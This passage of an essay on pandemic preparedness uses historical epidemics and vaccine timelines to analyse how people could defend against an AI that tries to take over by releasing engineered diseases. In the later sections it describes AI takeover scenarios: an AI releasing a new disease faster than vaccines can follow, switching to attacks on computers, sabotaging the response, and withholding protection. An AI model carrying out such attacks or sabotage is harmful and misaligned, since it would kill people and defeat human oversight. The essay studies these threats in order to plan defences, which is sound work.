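Governments and companies now want to respond in less than a third of that time. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) tracks an international effort to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days. According to Pasteur Network's summary of the report, *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (January 2026), the target is still out of reach in many areas, investment is falling, and the work relies heavily on a few funders.

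An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has since tested the target. A vaccine against the most common Ebola virus has been licensed since 2019, but this epidemic is caused by a related virus called Bundibugyo. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths by September 13, with no licensed vaccine. By then CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, was supporting five candidates. The fifth had not reached human trials in late August, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). More than 100 days had passed by September 13, because the Congolese authorities' situation report for that day was their 122nd, and it would have taken them longer than 100 days to reach that number even if they had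 issued one every day.

Early detection is also patchy. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found that outbreaks in 2025, including mpox, measles and Ebola, exposed persistent weaknesses in detection. Many countries test sewage for known viruses. Finding an unknown one requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which far fewer sites do. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* reports that Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID-19 response, has founded a company to detect emerging biological threats.

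Some defenses don't require knowing which disease is spreading. A good respirator filters out at least 95 percent of fine airborne particles, whatever virus they carry. But in early 2020 the US government's stockpile held about 12 million disposable respirators, and officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable respirators last for months, so the country would need far fewer of them, but most households and workplaces have none.

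Far-ultraviolet light, at around 222 nanometers, damages viruses and bacteria in the air but hardly penetrates the outer layer of human skin. In a room-sized test chamber, lamps that emit it cut airborne bacteria by about 98 percent. Companies already sell these lamps, but few buildings use them. Researchers are still studying their long-term safety and the ozone they produce, so using them for widespread protection is still only a plan.

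### Attack time and adaptation time

How much these defenses would help against an AI depends on two lengths of time. The attack time, $T_a$, is how long the attacker needs to gain a decisive lead. The adaptation time, $T_d$, is how long the defenders need to notice the danger, develop a defense and get it to enough people:

$$T_d = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{develop}} + t_{\text{distribute}}.$$

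A new defense can change the outcome only if $T_d$ is shorter than $T_a$. Suppose people need one month to notice a new disease, three to develop a vaccine and two to distribute it. If the AI needs a year to win, people have six months left to use their recovered strength. If the contest is over in one month, the vaccine arrives five months too late, and even a 100-day vaccine would be more than two months late, so only defenses already in place on the first day could help.

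| Protection | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Acquired immunity in Tenochtitlan | About two months, for those who survived |
| Inoculation in colonial Guatemala | About 260 years after smallpox reached Mexico |
| The Balmis expedition's arrival in Mexico | About 284 years after smallpox |
| First authorized COVID-19 vaccine | 326 days after scientists published the genome |
| Goal of the 100 Days Mission | 100 days |

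Early detection of smallpox could have mattered as much to Tenochtitlan as fast vaccine development. If work had started with the first case in the city, a vaccine developed as fast as the first COVID-19 vaccine would have been ready at about the time the city fell, and a 100-day vaccine would have been ready about 40 days after the epidemic there had ended. If the defenders had started work when smallpox reached the coast, in April or May 1520, a 100-day vaccine would have been ready in August or early September, probably just before the disease reached the city.

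Defenders can also lengthen the attack time. Suppose they discover a disease when 1,000 people have it, and the number infected doubles every 5 days. If growth continued at that rate, the number infected after 100 days would be

$$1{,}000 \times 2^{100/5} \approx 1 \text{ billion}.$$

If respirators and cleaner air lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, the total would be $1{,}000 \times 2^5 = 32{,}000$. Real epidemics slow as people become immune or stay at home, so the first figure is too high, but the difference would still be very large. Slowing the disease allows more time for the vaccine to arrive. Distributing a fix can take much longer than making it, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage.

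### An opponent that can adapt

Unlike the smallpox that Balmis vaccinated people against, an intelligent opponent could watch its victims adapt and change its method. If people needed 100 days to make a vaccine for each new disease and an AI released another every 50 days, there would soon always be two diseases without a vaccine. Mexico went through something similar, though unplanned, between 1520 and 1576, when one new disease after another undid much of the benefit of better care. An AI could also switch from spreading disease to attacking computers.

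This is a serious objection to taking comfort in the speed of modern vaccines, but an attacker would also need time to change methods. Using AI to design viruses still involves a huge amount of manual laboratory work, according to Axios. Each new disease would require more materials and helpers, and would give people another chance to discover who was behind it. An AI could avoid some of the delay by preparing several diseases before releasing the first, but it would then have to keep a larger project secret.

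Respirators and clean air would also protect against a second or third airborne disease, so the AI could not defeat them just by changing the virus. It would need a disease that spreads some other way, or another kind of attack.

A common reply to the objection is that defenders will have AI too, which is reasonable but not guaranteed to hold. Google DeepMind has announced a program to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, and a former senior US health official told Axios that AI and biotechnology give people a better chance against a pandemic than they had in 2020.

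AI would make vaccine development much faster only if it sped up the slow steps. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome was published, and American regulators authorized it 340 days later. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have cut the total by less than 1 percent. Most of the time went into trials and manufacturing, where AI can help with planning but cannot make a volunteer's immune system respond any faster. To use AI's speed fully, governments would need spare factories and agreed rules for emergency trials before an attack began.

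The defenders' AI would also have to be on their side. A copy of the model attempting the takeover might sabotage the response, and even a different model might share the attacker's blind spots. People would need an AI that they had good reason to trust and that was nearly as capable as the attacker. A far more capable attacker could change its methods faster than the defenders' AI could work out what was happening.

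Finally, a defense has to reach the people whose loss would decide the contest, including those who run power stations, hospitals and governments. Cass could leave out the Mandans because he alone controlled the program. If governments handed vaccine production and distribution to one AI, and that AI attempted a takeover, it could likewise decide who went unprotected.
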